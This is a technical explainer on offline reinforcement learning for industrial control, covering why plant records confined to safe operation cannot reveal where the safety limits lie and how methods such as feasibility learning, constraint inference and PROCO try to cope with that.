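# Control policies learned from data confined to a safe operating region

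## Control policies learned from plant records

A control policy is a rule that maps the observed state of a plant to a control action, such as a valve position or a coolant temperature. Control engineers call it a feedback controller and usually derive it from a physical model or tune it by hand. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also trained policies, now mostly neural networks, on records from ordinary plant operation. This requires no experiments on the plant, but the policy can learn only from what the records contain. Because plants must stay within safety limits, such as a maximum temperature, their records cover normal operation in detail but contain almost no data from outside it.

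### One reactor, one hundred start-ups

In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) simulated a small plant, a one-cubic-metre stirred tank in which a monomer turns into polymer and releases heat. The tank starts at 350 K with no polymer and no initiator, the chemical that triggers the reaction. A controller must bring the polymer concentration to 100 kg/m³ and hold the temperature at 350 K. If the reaction releases heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it, the temperature rises out of control.

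The state of this plant is a list of five numbers: the temperature and the concentrations of monomer, initiator, polymer and radicals (the reactive fragments from which polymer chains grow). Every 30 minutes the controller chooses an action with two parts. It sets the initiator feed between 0 and 2.5 kg/h and the coolant temperature between 280 and 400 K. A reward then scores the result. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, reuse the reactor with the reward

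$$r_k = 50\left(e^{-\varepsilon_k/0.05^2}-\varepsilon_k\right)+5000\,(\varepsilon_{k-1}-\varepsilon_k),$$

where $\varepsilon_k = (P_k/100-1)^2+(T_k/350-1)^2$ is the squared distance of polymer concentration $P$ and temperature $T$ from their targets. The first term is worth 50 per step when both are on target, about 36 when the temperature alone is 10 K off, and −50 in the empty reactor. The second rewards progress, and it adds up to about 5,000 over a successful start-up however long that takes.

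A policy should maximise the return $G_k=\sum_j \gamma^j r_{k+j}$, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones discounted. Chan and colleagues use $\gamma=0.9$, so a reward five hours ahead counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

The behaviour policy is whatever controller or operator produced the records. Here it is a pair of PI controllers, which respond to the present error and its accumulated sum. One sets the initiator feed from the polymer error, and the other sets the coolant from the temperature error. Durkin and colleagues ran 100 start-ups of 100 hours each, scaling the controllers' gains by random factors between 0.3 and 1 before every run. This produced 20,000 transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

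In all 100 runs the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, a span of 4.3 K, or less than 4% of the actuator's 120 K range. (Durkin and colleagues also list coolant limits of 300 to 355 K, which would raise the share to 8%, but their action scaling uses the wider range.) The data therefore don't show how the reactor behaves with coolant at 330 K or 360 K, yet a learned policy can output either temperature. The recorded region, which the technical literature calls the support of the data, is the set of combinations of state and action that the data cover. It is defined by combinations because coolant at 344 K may be common early in a start-up and absent from the records of a reactor that has already settled.

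### Two routes from records to a policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes the reward and adjusts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines offline, or batch, reinforcement learning as learning from historical data only, with no further interaction with the environment. Process engineers often relax this restriction. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller for acidity in open photobioreactors that first learned to imitate a conventional controller from its records, then continued learning daily on the real plant. A temperature controller for an industrial distillation column was likewise trained on historical data before being tuned online. Where a plant's owner does not permit such tuning, the controller must learn from the fixed dataset alone.

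One route from that dataset to a policy goes through a dynamics model, a learned function $f_\phi$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard recipe. They first fit neural networks to the recorded transitions by minimising the squared error between predicted and actual next states. Then they let a candidate policy $\pi_\theta$ run inside the fitted model. The policy proposes an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy acts on that prediction, and so on for $H$ steps. With $K$ separately trained models and $N$ starting states from the records, training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that maximise

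$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r\big(s_t,\ \pi_\theta(s_t),\ f_{\phi_k}(s_t,\pi_\theta(s_t))\big).$$

For the reactor, 200 chained predictions simulate one start-up. Because the networks are differentiable, a computer can calculate how a small change in $\theta$ would alter the simulated return and adjust the policy to increase it.

The other approach skips the model and fits a critic, a learned function $\hat Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The simplest way to fit one is by regression on the known return $G_k$ of each recorded transition. Chan and colleagues do this, so their critic estimates the return from taking one chosen action and then following the old operating practice. Many other methods train the critic on the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$, the immediate reward plus the critic's own discounted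 estimate for the best next action. These methods can search for a whole sequence of better actions, but they rely on the critic's estimates for actions that may never have been tried. With either kind of critic, the policy is to take the action that maximises $\hat Q(s,a)$ in the current state. A second network can learn to output that action, or a numerical solver can search for it at each control step.

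Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write that the model route typically needs fewer samples and can attach an uncertainty estimate to the learned dynamics. They list no intrinsic stability or safety guarantee for the critic route. Experiments also give the model route some support. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), methods with a dynamics model had the best average performance on most of the control objectives for a tokamak, a magnetic fusion device, though no single method was best on every task. The test environment was itself a model fitted to past discharges, which may favour model-based methods.

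### Why plant records are narrow

The reactor's narrow range of coolant temperatures is typical of industrial data. An automatic controller is meant to hold a plant steady, so a good one leaves little variation to learn from. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes an oil well whose historical data show the process in steady state most of the time. The dynamic data used to fit a model of the well came from downhole pressures of roughly 75 to 80 kgf/cm². Data centres have the same problem. According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), records from routine rule-based cooling control vary little and cover few of the possible states and actions.

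Feedback also makes the remaining variation in actions depend on the state. If a controller always takes the same action in a given state, the data cannot show what a different action would have done. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to process analytics, warns that closed-loop operation introduces correlations that open-loop data lack. In a reactor under temperature control, for instance, cold coolant tends to coincide with a hot tank because the controller responds to heat by cooling. A model that lacks part of the state can wrongly infer that cold coolant heats the tank. In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) list this risk of learning wrong transition relationships among the difficulties they met when applying offline reinforcement learning in practice.

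Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) observe in *NeoRL* that human operators usually take conservative actions that follow inherited knowledge, because random exploration is expensive and risky. In the published version, Qin, Zhang and colleagues add that data can also be scarce. For example, an urban power network that responds every five minutes yields only about 52 trajectories a year if each trajectory lasts a week.

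Trying other settings and recording the results would add variety to a plant's records, but owners can hardly allow it. Swazinna and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, give turbine and factory control as cases where exploration could be dangerous or prohibitively expensive. Plants do sometimes permit a step test, in which engineers agree with plant staff on a deliberate change to one setting and watch the response. *Data Quality Over Quantity* recommends a step test where the historical data is mostly steady-state. The test adds a little variety while staying within limits that the staff already trust.

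Early batch methods paid little attention to what lies outside the data because they generally assumed broad coverage. According to *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024), they mostly assumed data from uniformly random actions, which explore the environment fairly well. Swazinna and colleagues similarly say that algorithms of the early 2000s tended to assume a balanced set of transitions spanning the whole space of states and actions.

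### The Industrial Benchmark

Researchers cannot test an unproven policy on a working turbine, so much of the evidence comes from the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that Siemens researchers published for this purpose. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*. They designed it to be as hard to control as gas and wind turbines, without copying any real machine.

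A policy observes six variables. The setpoint $p$ is an outside influence that no action can change, comparable to the load on a power plant or the wind speed at a turbine. Velocity $v$, gain $g$ and shift $h$ are the three steering variables, each with a range of 0 to 100. Consumption $c$ and fatigue $f$ measure the cost of running and the wear, and the reward is $-c-3f$. An action is a triple of numbers between −1 and 1 that moves the steering variables by

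$$v \to v+\Delta v,\qquad g \to g+10\,\Delta g,\qquad h \to h+5.75\,\Delta h,$$

with a hard stop at 0 and at 100. The step sizes differ greatly. Gain can cross half its range in five steps, while velocity needs fifty.

Raising velocity and gain reduces wear but increases operating cost. For setpoint $p$, velocity $v$ and gain $g$, the underlying operating cost is $\exp\big((2p+4v+2.5g)/100\big)$, and basic fatigue is the larger of $30000/(5v+100)-0.01g^2$ and zero. At a setpoint of 50, raising velocity and gain together from 30 to 70 increases the operating cost from about 19 to 257 and reduces basic fatigue from 111 to 18. Fatigue reaches zero just below 80, so raising them further only adds to the operating cost, which is about 1,800 at 100. The best policy makes shift oscillate around a centre that depends on the setpoint, so no fixed operating point is optimal.

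The policy observes only six of the 20 numbers needed to describe the state completely. Nine of the hidden numbers are past operating costs, which affect consumption after a delay of five to nine steps. Three more track the position in the shift cycle. The last two drive fatigue. If either reaches 1.2, it can grow by 10% per step, and fatigue jumps to a high level. In a 200-step run with random actions that Hein and colleagues plot, this happened between steps 80 and 100. To compensate for the hidden numbers, experimenters give the policy a window of recent observations, and Najib and colleagues use fifteen.

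Hein and colleagues proposed two kinds of dataset for batch learning. The easy kind comes from random actions, for example 1,000 steps at each of ten setpoints. The realistic kind comes from a safe but mediocre behaviour policy with limited randomness, so the data omit large parts of the state space. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later covered the range between them with sixteen datasets, in which 0% to 100% of the actions are random and good, mediocre and bad controllers supply the rest.

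### Random actions within fixed bounds

Most of these datasets are narrow because of both the controller's behaviour and the limits on the plant. Najib and colleagues built a dataset that isolates the effect of the limits. They drew actions uniformly at random, as the early batch methods assumed, but restricted the states to a safety bound of [30, 70] on variables that range over [0, 100]. They recorded five runs of 200 steps, which gives 1,000 transitions. For comparison, they made a dataset from a controller that steers all three variables towards 50, with 33% randomness added. They likened this controller to a technician who keeps the machine near a familiar setting. Its runs start anywhere between 0 and 100, so they include some states that the bounded dataset excludes.

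Inside the bounds, the random actions show how the simulated plant responds to moves in every direction, without the correlations a controller would introduce. The data contain nothing from outside the bounds. The experimenters chose the bounds, and the equations for cost and fatigue do not change at 30 or 70.

The bounded region is smaller than its edges suggest. Each steering variable keeps 40% of its range, and with three variables the recorded share of the volume is

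$$0.4\times0.4\times0.4 = 0.064,$$

or 6.4%. Even that is an upper limit. Velocity moves by at most one unit per step, and under random actions it typically drifts only about 8 units from its starting point in 200 steps, so five runs may leave gaps within the bounds as well. Gain takes steps of up to ten and covers its permitted range easily.

The large gain steps also make the bounds easy to cross. From the middle of the region, two full moves bring gain to 70 and a third takes it to 80. The dataset has no examples of how the plant behaves there or which action would bring it back. The simulator still accepts the move, and the trained network still outputs an action at the next step, which raises the question of how a policy trained on such data will behave outside it.

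## What safe records reveal about where danger begins

Leaving the recorded region is not necessarily dangerous. A tank whose records stop at 62 °C may be safe at 65 °C and unsafe at 75 °C. To stop in time, a policy needs information about where the limit is, and the records are the obvious source.

### Within the limit, feasible, recorded

A violation function $h$ assigns each state a number that is positive if the state is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. For a maximum temperature of 70 °C, we can use $h(s)=T-70$, where $T$ is the temperature in °C. The condition $h(s)\le 0$ means only that the state is within the limit now, so a tank at 69 °C satisfies it even if the temperature is rising too fast for the cooling system to stop.

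The feasible region takes the future into account. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, call a state feasible if some policy can start from it and satisfy the constraint at every future step. They call it infeasible if every policy eventually violates the constraint. To calculate this, follow the plant from state $s$ under some policy $\pi$, note $h$ at every step and keep the highest value. Then pick the policy for which that worst value is lowest:

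$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The feasible region is the set of states with $V_h^*(s)\le 0$. The calculation of $V_h^*$ comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory concerned with which states a controller can reach or avoid.

A tank with a limit of 70 °C is now at 66 °C. Its state consists of its temperature and the rate at which that temperature is rising. In this simple model, full cooling lowers the rate by 1 °C per minute at the start of each minute, and the rate then stays constant for that minute. If the temperature is rising at 4 °C per minute when full cooling begins, it rises another 3, 2 and 1 °C and peaks at 72 °C. If it is rising at 3 °C per minute, it rises another 2 and 1 °C and peaks at 69 °C.

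At 66 °C neither tank has violated the limit, but $V_h^*$ is 2 for the faster one and −1 for the slower one. The faster tank will pass 70 °C in the second minute even with full cooling. The slower tank can stay below 70 °C only if the policy starts full cooling at once. After one minute without cooling, it is at 69 °C and still rising at 3 °C per minute, and it then peaks at 72 °C even with full cooling. The function $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the worst future value after taking action $a$ first and the best possible actions from then on. For the slower tank, it is −1 for full cooling and 2 for waiting.

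For whole-number rates $v$ of 1 or more, a state in this model is feasible if $T+v(v-1)/2\le 70$. The highest feasible temperature is 69 °C at a rise of 2 °C per minute, 67 °C at 3, 64 °C at 4 and 60 °C at 5. The boundary depends on the plant's dynamics as much as on its temperature limit. If the rate fell smoothly instead of in one-minute steps, the two tanks would peak at 74 and 70.5 °C, both above the 70 °C limit.

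Every feasible state is within the limit, since the maximum over time includes the present. The recorded region has no fixed relation to the set of feasible states or the set of states within the limit, because it depends on what the operators did. If they kept the tank below 62 °C and never let it rise faster than 2 °C per minute, the records omit many feasible states.

Records can also contain doomed states without any violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of robot data collection in which someone stops the run whenever the robot is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but without the intervention the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. An emergency shutdown in a plant can leave the same kind of record. If it stops a run at 66 °C, with the temperature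 rising at 4 °C per minute, the log shows no violation, although the ordinary cooling could not have prevented one.

### Why safe records alone cannot locate the limit

Suppose the highest temperature in a tank's records is 62 °C and nobody has told the learner about the limit of 70 °C. A better learning method will not find that limit, whether or not it uses a neural network.

The records list states, actions, rewards and next states, but have no column for $h$. Adding a column for violations would not help, because every recorded state was safe and every row would have the same entry. The transitions don't show the limit either, because heat flows by the same laws at 69 °C and at 71 °C. People set the limit where they decided that the risk to the vessel or the product becomes too high. If the operators, who stayed well below 70 °C, would have run the tank the same way with a limit of 80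 °C, then their actions don't show which limit applied.

Two tanks that differ only in their limits, 70 °C for one and 80 °C for the other, produce the same records with the same probability. A method that receives only the records must give the same limit for both tanks, so it is wrong about at least one of them. More records of the same kind would not help, because they show only that the limit is not below 62 °C.

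The premise about physics can be slightly wrong. A reaction may speed up measurably well below the temperature at which it runs away, and a chemist might recognize that as a warning. But the chemist would be relying on knowledge of reactions that the records don't contain.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give the example of a robot crossing a 5×5 grid in which some cells are forbidden. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, possible layouts. Four safe journeys show that 17 cells are safe, which leaves 256 possible layouts for the other eight. One of these has no forbidden cells, and no number of safe journeys can rule it out.

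### Feasibility methods on safe-only data

The same problem appears in the arithmetic of methods that learn the feasible region from data. Most of them apply a one-step rule, the feasible Bellman update, to each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\},\qquad V_h(s')=\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a').$$

The worst value of $h$ from the current state onward is the larger of its current value and the worst value from the next state onward. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes repeated updates converge to one answer. Data often record only whether a violation occurred, so these methods use two values of $h$. Keswani and colleagues set $h$ to −1 for safe states and 25 for unsafe ones.

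If the data contain no violations, $h$ is −1 everywhere, and $Q_h=-1$ solves the equation for every recorded state and action. The method then rates all of them as perfectly safe, including the tank at 66 °C, which can no longer avoid a violation. Keswani and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that their dataset contains both safe and unsafe trajectories.

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Wang and Zhang replace the values with a sequence of shrinking sets. ("Viable" is their word for feasible.) The first set, $K_0$, holds every state with no violation. Each later set $K_{k+1}$ keeps the states in $K_k$ from which some action leads back into $K_k$, so $K_k$ holds the states that can stay safe for another $k$ steps. The tank rising at 4 °C per minute belongs to $K_0$ and $K_1$ but not $K_2$, because it can stay under 70 °C for only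 one more minute. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the sets shrink to exactly the feasible region.

To learn the sets from data, they train a network at each layer to predict the label

$$Y_k=(1-z)\,b_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the transition ended in a violation and $b_{k-1}(s')$ is 1 if the next state belongs to the previous set. This works well when the data contain violations. For a simulated car that drives at constant speed around an obstacle, the set learned from 200,000 transitions overlapped a numerically computed reference by 99.34%. On 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, the resulting policy stayed within the average cost limit every time.

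Under the label formula, however, the method needs violations in the data to start. With safe-only data, $z$ is 0 for every transition and every recorded next state belongs to $K_0$. Every label is therefore 1, in the first layer and all later ones, so no label excludes a recorded state. Wang and Zhang's guarantee for the learned sets doesn't solve this problem, because it requires accurate probability estimates at every state still in the set, including states with no recorded transitions.

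### Inferring the limit from the operators' choices

The easiest premise to challenge is that the operators would have behaved the same under a different limit. If a higher temperature would have finished every batch sooner and they never used it, perhaps something stopped them.

Chou and colleagues turn this suspicion into a method for robots. They assume that the demonstrator was minimising a known quantity, such as path length, and that each demonstration completes its task with the lowest value, or nearly the lowest, possible without breaking a rule. They also assume that the robot's dynamics, its control limits, and the start and goal are known. Any path that meets these conditions and has a lower value than the demonstration must break the unknown rule, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

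The method uses random sampling to find paths that score better than a demonstration on the task's objective. Starting from one such path, it picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of better-scoring paths, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and looks for ways to label each cell 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. The labels along every demonstration must add up to 0, and those along every better-scoring path must add up to at least 1. A cell must be unsafe if every valid labelling gives it a 1.

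In the 5×5 grid, this reduces the number of possible layouts after four demonstrations from 256 to 3. The three layouts differ in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. No further demonstration can determine which layout is correct, because no task has a more efficient path that passes through only one of the two cells.

If a path through many unknown cells has a lower cost than the demonstration, that shows only that at least one of those cells is unsafe. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per time step, their method can prove states unsafe only within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden region. That would be enough to keep a robot out if the method recovered the whole edge, but it often doesn't. When the cost is path length, for instance, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no information about the cells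 beside it.

The assumptions fit a process plant badly. Operators tend to be conservative, as Qin, Gao and colleagues observed, so a temperature they never use may still be safe. The reactor records of Durkin and colleagues come from controllers with randomly scaled gains, which can hardly all be near-optimal for the same cost. If the method treated their behaviour as optimal, it would probably set the limit too tightly. Chou and colleagues tested imperfect demonstrations from people in a driving simulator. They treated paths below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and for paths between 90% and 100%, they lowered the probability of being unsafe from one to zero. The resulting map of unsafe cells had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

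The method also needs the dynamics along paths that nobody took. Without a physical model of the plant, these would have to come from a learned model, which has no data there. The method is also in tension with the purpose of offline reinforcement learning, which is meant to improve on the behaviour policy. If that policy were already optimal within the limit, engineers would have nothing to gain by training a new one for the same task. Chou and colleagues don't face this problem, because they want to transfer a constraint to new tasks.

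### Adding examples of undesired behaviour

A learner can also be shown examples of bad behaviour instead of having to infer it. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts from a small set of "non-preferred" runs, which achieve a high reward but violate constraints, and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad runs. It trains a network to assign every state–action pair a cost between 0 and 1. The individual steps of the bad runs aren't labelled, so the network learns by comparing groups of runs, where the average total cost of $K$ bad runs should exceed that of $K$ unlabelled runs.

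That ordering holds if the unlabelled group contains at least one good run and the bad runs all have similar costs. Burnwal and colleagues assume both. If a quarter of the unlabelled runs are good, a group of eight contains at least one with probability $1-0.75^8\approx0.90$, and larger groups make the comparison more reliable. The policy then imitates the unlabelled runs, giving more weight to those with a low estimated cost. Across six simulated robot tasks, each with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled runs, the median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's.

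*OSIL*, a successor by the same researchers (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), accepts unlabelled runs with any degree of violation. On a task in which a robot circles close to a boundary, performance gradually declined as the researchers reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, since fewer examples cover fewer kinds of bad behaviour. The method still outperformed its competitors with each number of bad runs, but the researchers name its reliance on a large supply of high-reward runs as a key limitation.

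Both methods train the cost network through a comparison that requires bad runs, and a plant that has always stayed within its limits has none. Its alarm and shutdown logs might serve as a substitute, but they mostly show approaches to the limit that ended before crossing it, while both methods are designed for runs that crossed it.

### Stating the limit in advance

Process engineers often know the limit. If the operating manual gives a maximum temperature of 70 °C, then $h(s)=T-70$ is correct for every state, including unrecorded ones. The argument about the two tanks no longer applies, because the learner is given the limit as well as the records.

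The feasible region is still unknown. The doomed tank was easy to identify only because the example specified what full cooling does. If the records never include a rise faster than 2 °C per minute, they don't show whether cooling works equally well at 4 °C per minute. To find the feasible region, a learner needs to know the limit and be able to predict how the system behaves as it approaches that limit.

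Xue and colleagues combine the two in PROCO (Proactive Cost Generation), an add-on for existing offline methods. PROCO estimates which states are feasible, and the host method uses that estimate to train the policy.

The method begins by fitting seven neural networks to the safe transitions and keeping the five that best predict held-out data. A large language model then writes the cost function, a short Python program that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The prompt contains a plain-language description of the limit, an explanation of each number in the observation, and an instruction to be a little conservative and also count near-violations as unsafe. The program must flag every one of 100 recorded unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

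In one task, a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from hazards and must not touch any pillar. The first program flagged hazards within 0.30 m and pillars within 0.45 m, which covered only 2% of the safe data. The second extended these distances to 0.60 m and 0.75 m and flagged 40% of the safe data. The third used 0.45 m for hazards and 0.60 m for pillars.

The extra margin compensates for errors in the dynamics model. Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound on the estimated worst future value of an infeasible state:

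$$\bar Q_h(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma^{t})\,h_{\min}+\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)]-\gamma^{t}\,t\,K\delta.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps to the point where the expected violation is greatest, $h_{\min}$ is the value of $h$ for a safe state, $\delta$ measures the model's error, and $K$ converts that error into an error in $h$. The method classifies the state as doomed only if the estimate is above zero, and the last term can pull it below zero. That term is small when the violation is only a step or two away, and a wider unsafe zone brings the violation closer.

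Suppose the cost function in the tank example treats 68 °C and above as unsafe. The tank at 66 °C rising at 4 °C per minute enters the unsafe zone after one minute instead of two, so one accurate prediction is enough to identify it. But the tank rising at 3 °C per minute also reaches 68 °C in one minute, so the margin rules it out too, even though full cooling would have kept it at 69 °C or below.

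### Simulated violations and a cautious update

PROCO then simulates the violations that the data lack. Starting from recorded states, it adds random noise to the current policy's actions and uses the dynamics model to predict what follows. It keeps only the simulated runs that the cost function flags. In the main experiments, it simulated a single step from each state, in ten batches of 50,000 states.

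On these simulated transitions, PROCO changes the feasible Bellman update to

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the different networks predict. The inner minimum still assumes that the policy will choose the best next action. The new maximum assumes that the most pessimistic network is right. If four networks predict that a tank will stay controllable and the fifth predicts that it won't, the fifth prediction counts.

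With a correct model, the update identifies doomed states. If every course of action leads to a violation within $t$ steps, the estimate is at least $h_{\min}+\gamma^t(h_{\max}-h_{\min})$, where $h_{\max}$ is the value of $h$ for an unsafe state. The doomed tank crosses 70 °C in its second minute, so with $h_{\min}=-1$, $h_{\max}=25$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is about 24.5, far above zero. The ordinary update on safe-only data gave −1 for the same state.

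### Seventeen tasks without unsafe data

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of robot simulations. In 12 of them, a robot moves around obstacles to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. In the other five, a robot is rewarded for speed but must stay under a speed limit. The researchers removed all unsafe data from existing datasets and trained six methods on the rest.

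Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. CDT also imitates them, but with a sequence model that receives target values for reward and cost. CCAC learns deliberately high estimates of future cost. LSPC, CAPS and FISOR use learned estimates of reward and cost to decide which recorded actions to favour, and Xue and colleagues ran each of these three both alone and with PROCO. FISOR pursues reward in states that it estimates to be feasible and tries to reduce violations in the others.

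| Method | Tasks rated safe | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 17 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| CDT | 1 of 17 | 7.84 | 0.57 |
| CCAC | 3 of 17 | 12.55 | 0.08 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 of 17 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 of 17 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

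Neither plain imitation nor FISOR alone was safe on any task when trained on safe-only data, and FISOR's mean cost was more than twice that of imitation. The arithmetic of the feasible Bellman update suggests this result, because when every state looks feasible, FISOR optimizes for reward everywhere and never uses the part of its objective that reduces violations.

PROCO reduced FISOR's mean cost from 10.70 to 0.60. Xue and colleagues count a policy as safe if its cost divided by ten is at most 1, so a policy can pass with ten units of cost, or ten unsafe time steps, per episode. A plant with a hard temperature limit could not use this standard. The mean cost was zero to two decimal places on only two of the 17 tasks.

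The improvement also came with a drop in reward from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest. On six tasks, FISOR with PROCO scored 0.03 or less, about as badly as the worst recorded run. Some of these policies may be safe largely because they hardly attempt the task.

### What PROCO needs besides safe records

PROCO uses the 100 unsafe samples per task only to check the cost function. In a task with a walking robot, the written speed limit was 2.3415. The first program flagged anything within 5% of it and still missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. The next used a 10% margin and missed one, and the last used 15%. The observation contains the speed at the end of each time step, which can differ from the speed during the step. The unsafe samples revealed this mismatch, which the written limit alone would not have done. A plant can have the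 same problem if a thermometer is some distance from the hottest point.

When Xue and colleagues removed both checks and used the language model's first program, mean cost rose from 0.60 to 1.45, and only 8 of the 17 tasks met the standard, according to their task-by-task results. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to a plant that has a written limit and no recorded violations.

FISOR's cost remains high on its own even when the data include a few unsafe samples. In a separate test, Xue and colleagues put back a tenth of the unsafe data. Over three random selections, FISOR's mean cost was between 6.75 and 7.05, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 with PROCO.

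The stripped datasets are also more informative than typical plant records. They come from runs that broke the constraints, so the remaining safe data can include states so close to a violation that a one-step simulation reaches it. By contrast, a one-step simulation from a tank at 62 °C whose temperature rises by at most 2 °C per minute would not come close to 70 °C. The rule that the cost function must flag at least 10% of the safe data would then push the margin down into ordinary operation, and the policy would learn to avoid temperatures at which the tank has always run safely.

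PROCO's main guarantee is that the method identifies every infeasible state if the discount is close enough to 1. This depends on two assumptions. First, every infeasible state must lead to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the policy does. Second, the true next state must be among the networks' predictions for every possible state and action. The second assumption covers states and actions far beyond the networks' training data, and Xue and colleagues concede that it rarely holds in practice.

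Another proof needs no assumption about the model. It shows that, for any state in the dataset, adding PROCO either does not lower the estimated danger or rates the state as infeasible. PROCO therefore doesn't make the host method's estimates for these states more optimistic. That doesn't make the policy safe, and the host methods alone were safe on at most two of the 17 tasks.

The model's errors quickly became more harmful as the simulations got longer. When Xue and colleagues simulated two steps instead of one, mean cost rose from 0.60 to 0.87. With five steps it rose to 4.41, almost the same as for plain imitation. The increase came mainly from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are hard to learn. Longer simulations did no comparable harm in the speed-limited tasks, where the model was more accurate.

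## What a learned model returns where it has no data

Where a learned function has no data, its mathematical form and training procedure determine what it returns. People often call the function "unconstrained" there, which is true only in the sense that the data do not determine its output. A network returns a number for any input, and for the common types of model one can predict that number roughly.

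### Two plants with the same records

Take a plant with one state $x$, such as the deviation of a temperature from its target, and one action $u$. The next state is $x'=ax+bu$. The behaviour policy is $u=-0.7x$, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. Suppose that one plant has $a=1.2$ and $b=1$, while another has $a=0.85$ and $b=0.5$. Under this policy their next states are

$$1.2x-0.7x=0.5x\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85x-0.5\times0.7x=0.5x.$$

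With the controller on, the deviation halves at every step in both plants, so their records are identical. With the controller off, a deviation of 10 °C grows to 62 °C in ten steps in the plant with $a=1.2$ and shrinks to 2 °C in the other. Under stronger control, $u=-2.5x$, each overshoot in the plant with $a=1.2$ is 30% larger than the last, while the other plant still settles.

Any pair with $a-0.7b=0.5$ fits these records equally well. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition for linear plants without noise. If the recorded states and actions are arranged in a matrix with one row per variable and one column per time step, the records identify the plant only if no row is a linear combination of the others. Here the condition fails because the action row is −0.7 times the state row. Longer records don't help, since each new column has the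 same ratio.

Testing a model on held-out records would not expose the problem, because every model on the line $a-0.7b=0.5$ predicts them perfectly. The models' predictions differ only once a new policy takes over, and the purpose of learning a model is to find a new policy. Bitmead (2025) makes this a central concern in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, explaining that engineers collect data in one operating environment and use them in another because a new controller changes how the plant behaves.

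van Waarde and colleagues also show that records too poor to identify a plant can still be enough to find a stabilising controller. In this example, that isn't worth much. Under a new policy $u=-kx$, the next state is $(0.5+(0.7-k)b)\,x$, and the only $k$ that keeps this stable for every possible $b$ is 0.7, the value already in use. If engineers know from elsewhere that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1, any $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2 works. For finding the best controller under a standard quadratic cost, van Waarde and colleagues find that the data must be essentially good enough to identify the plant.

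A learning algorithm still has to return one pair. If the model is linear and gradient descent starts from $a=b=0$, it converges to the smallest pair that fits, which is about $a=0.34$ and $b=-0.23$. The sign of $b$ is wrong for both plants. A policy trained inside this model would raise $u$ to lower the temperature, which would raise the temperature on either plant.

### Excitation and its price

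Control engineers know this difficulty from closed-loop identification, which means fitting a plant model to data recorded while a controller was responding to the plant. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a small example in which two plant parameters can be identified from open-loop data but not from closed-loop data. What engineers can recover from closed-loop data depends on what they know about the controller and which inputs they can vary.

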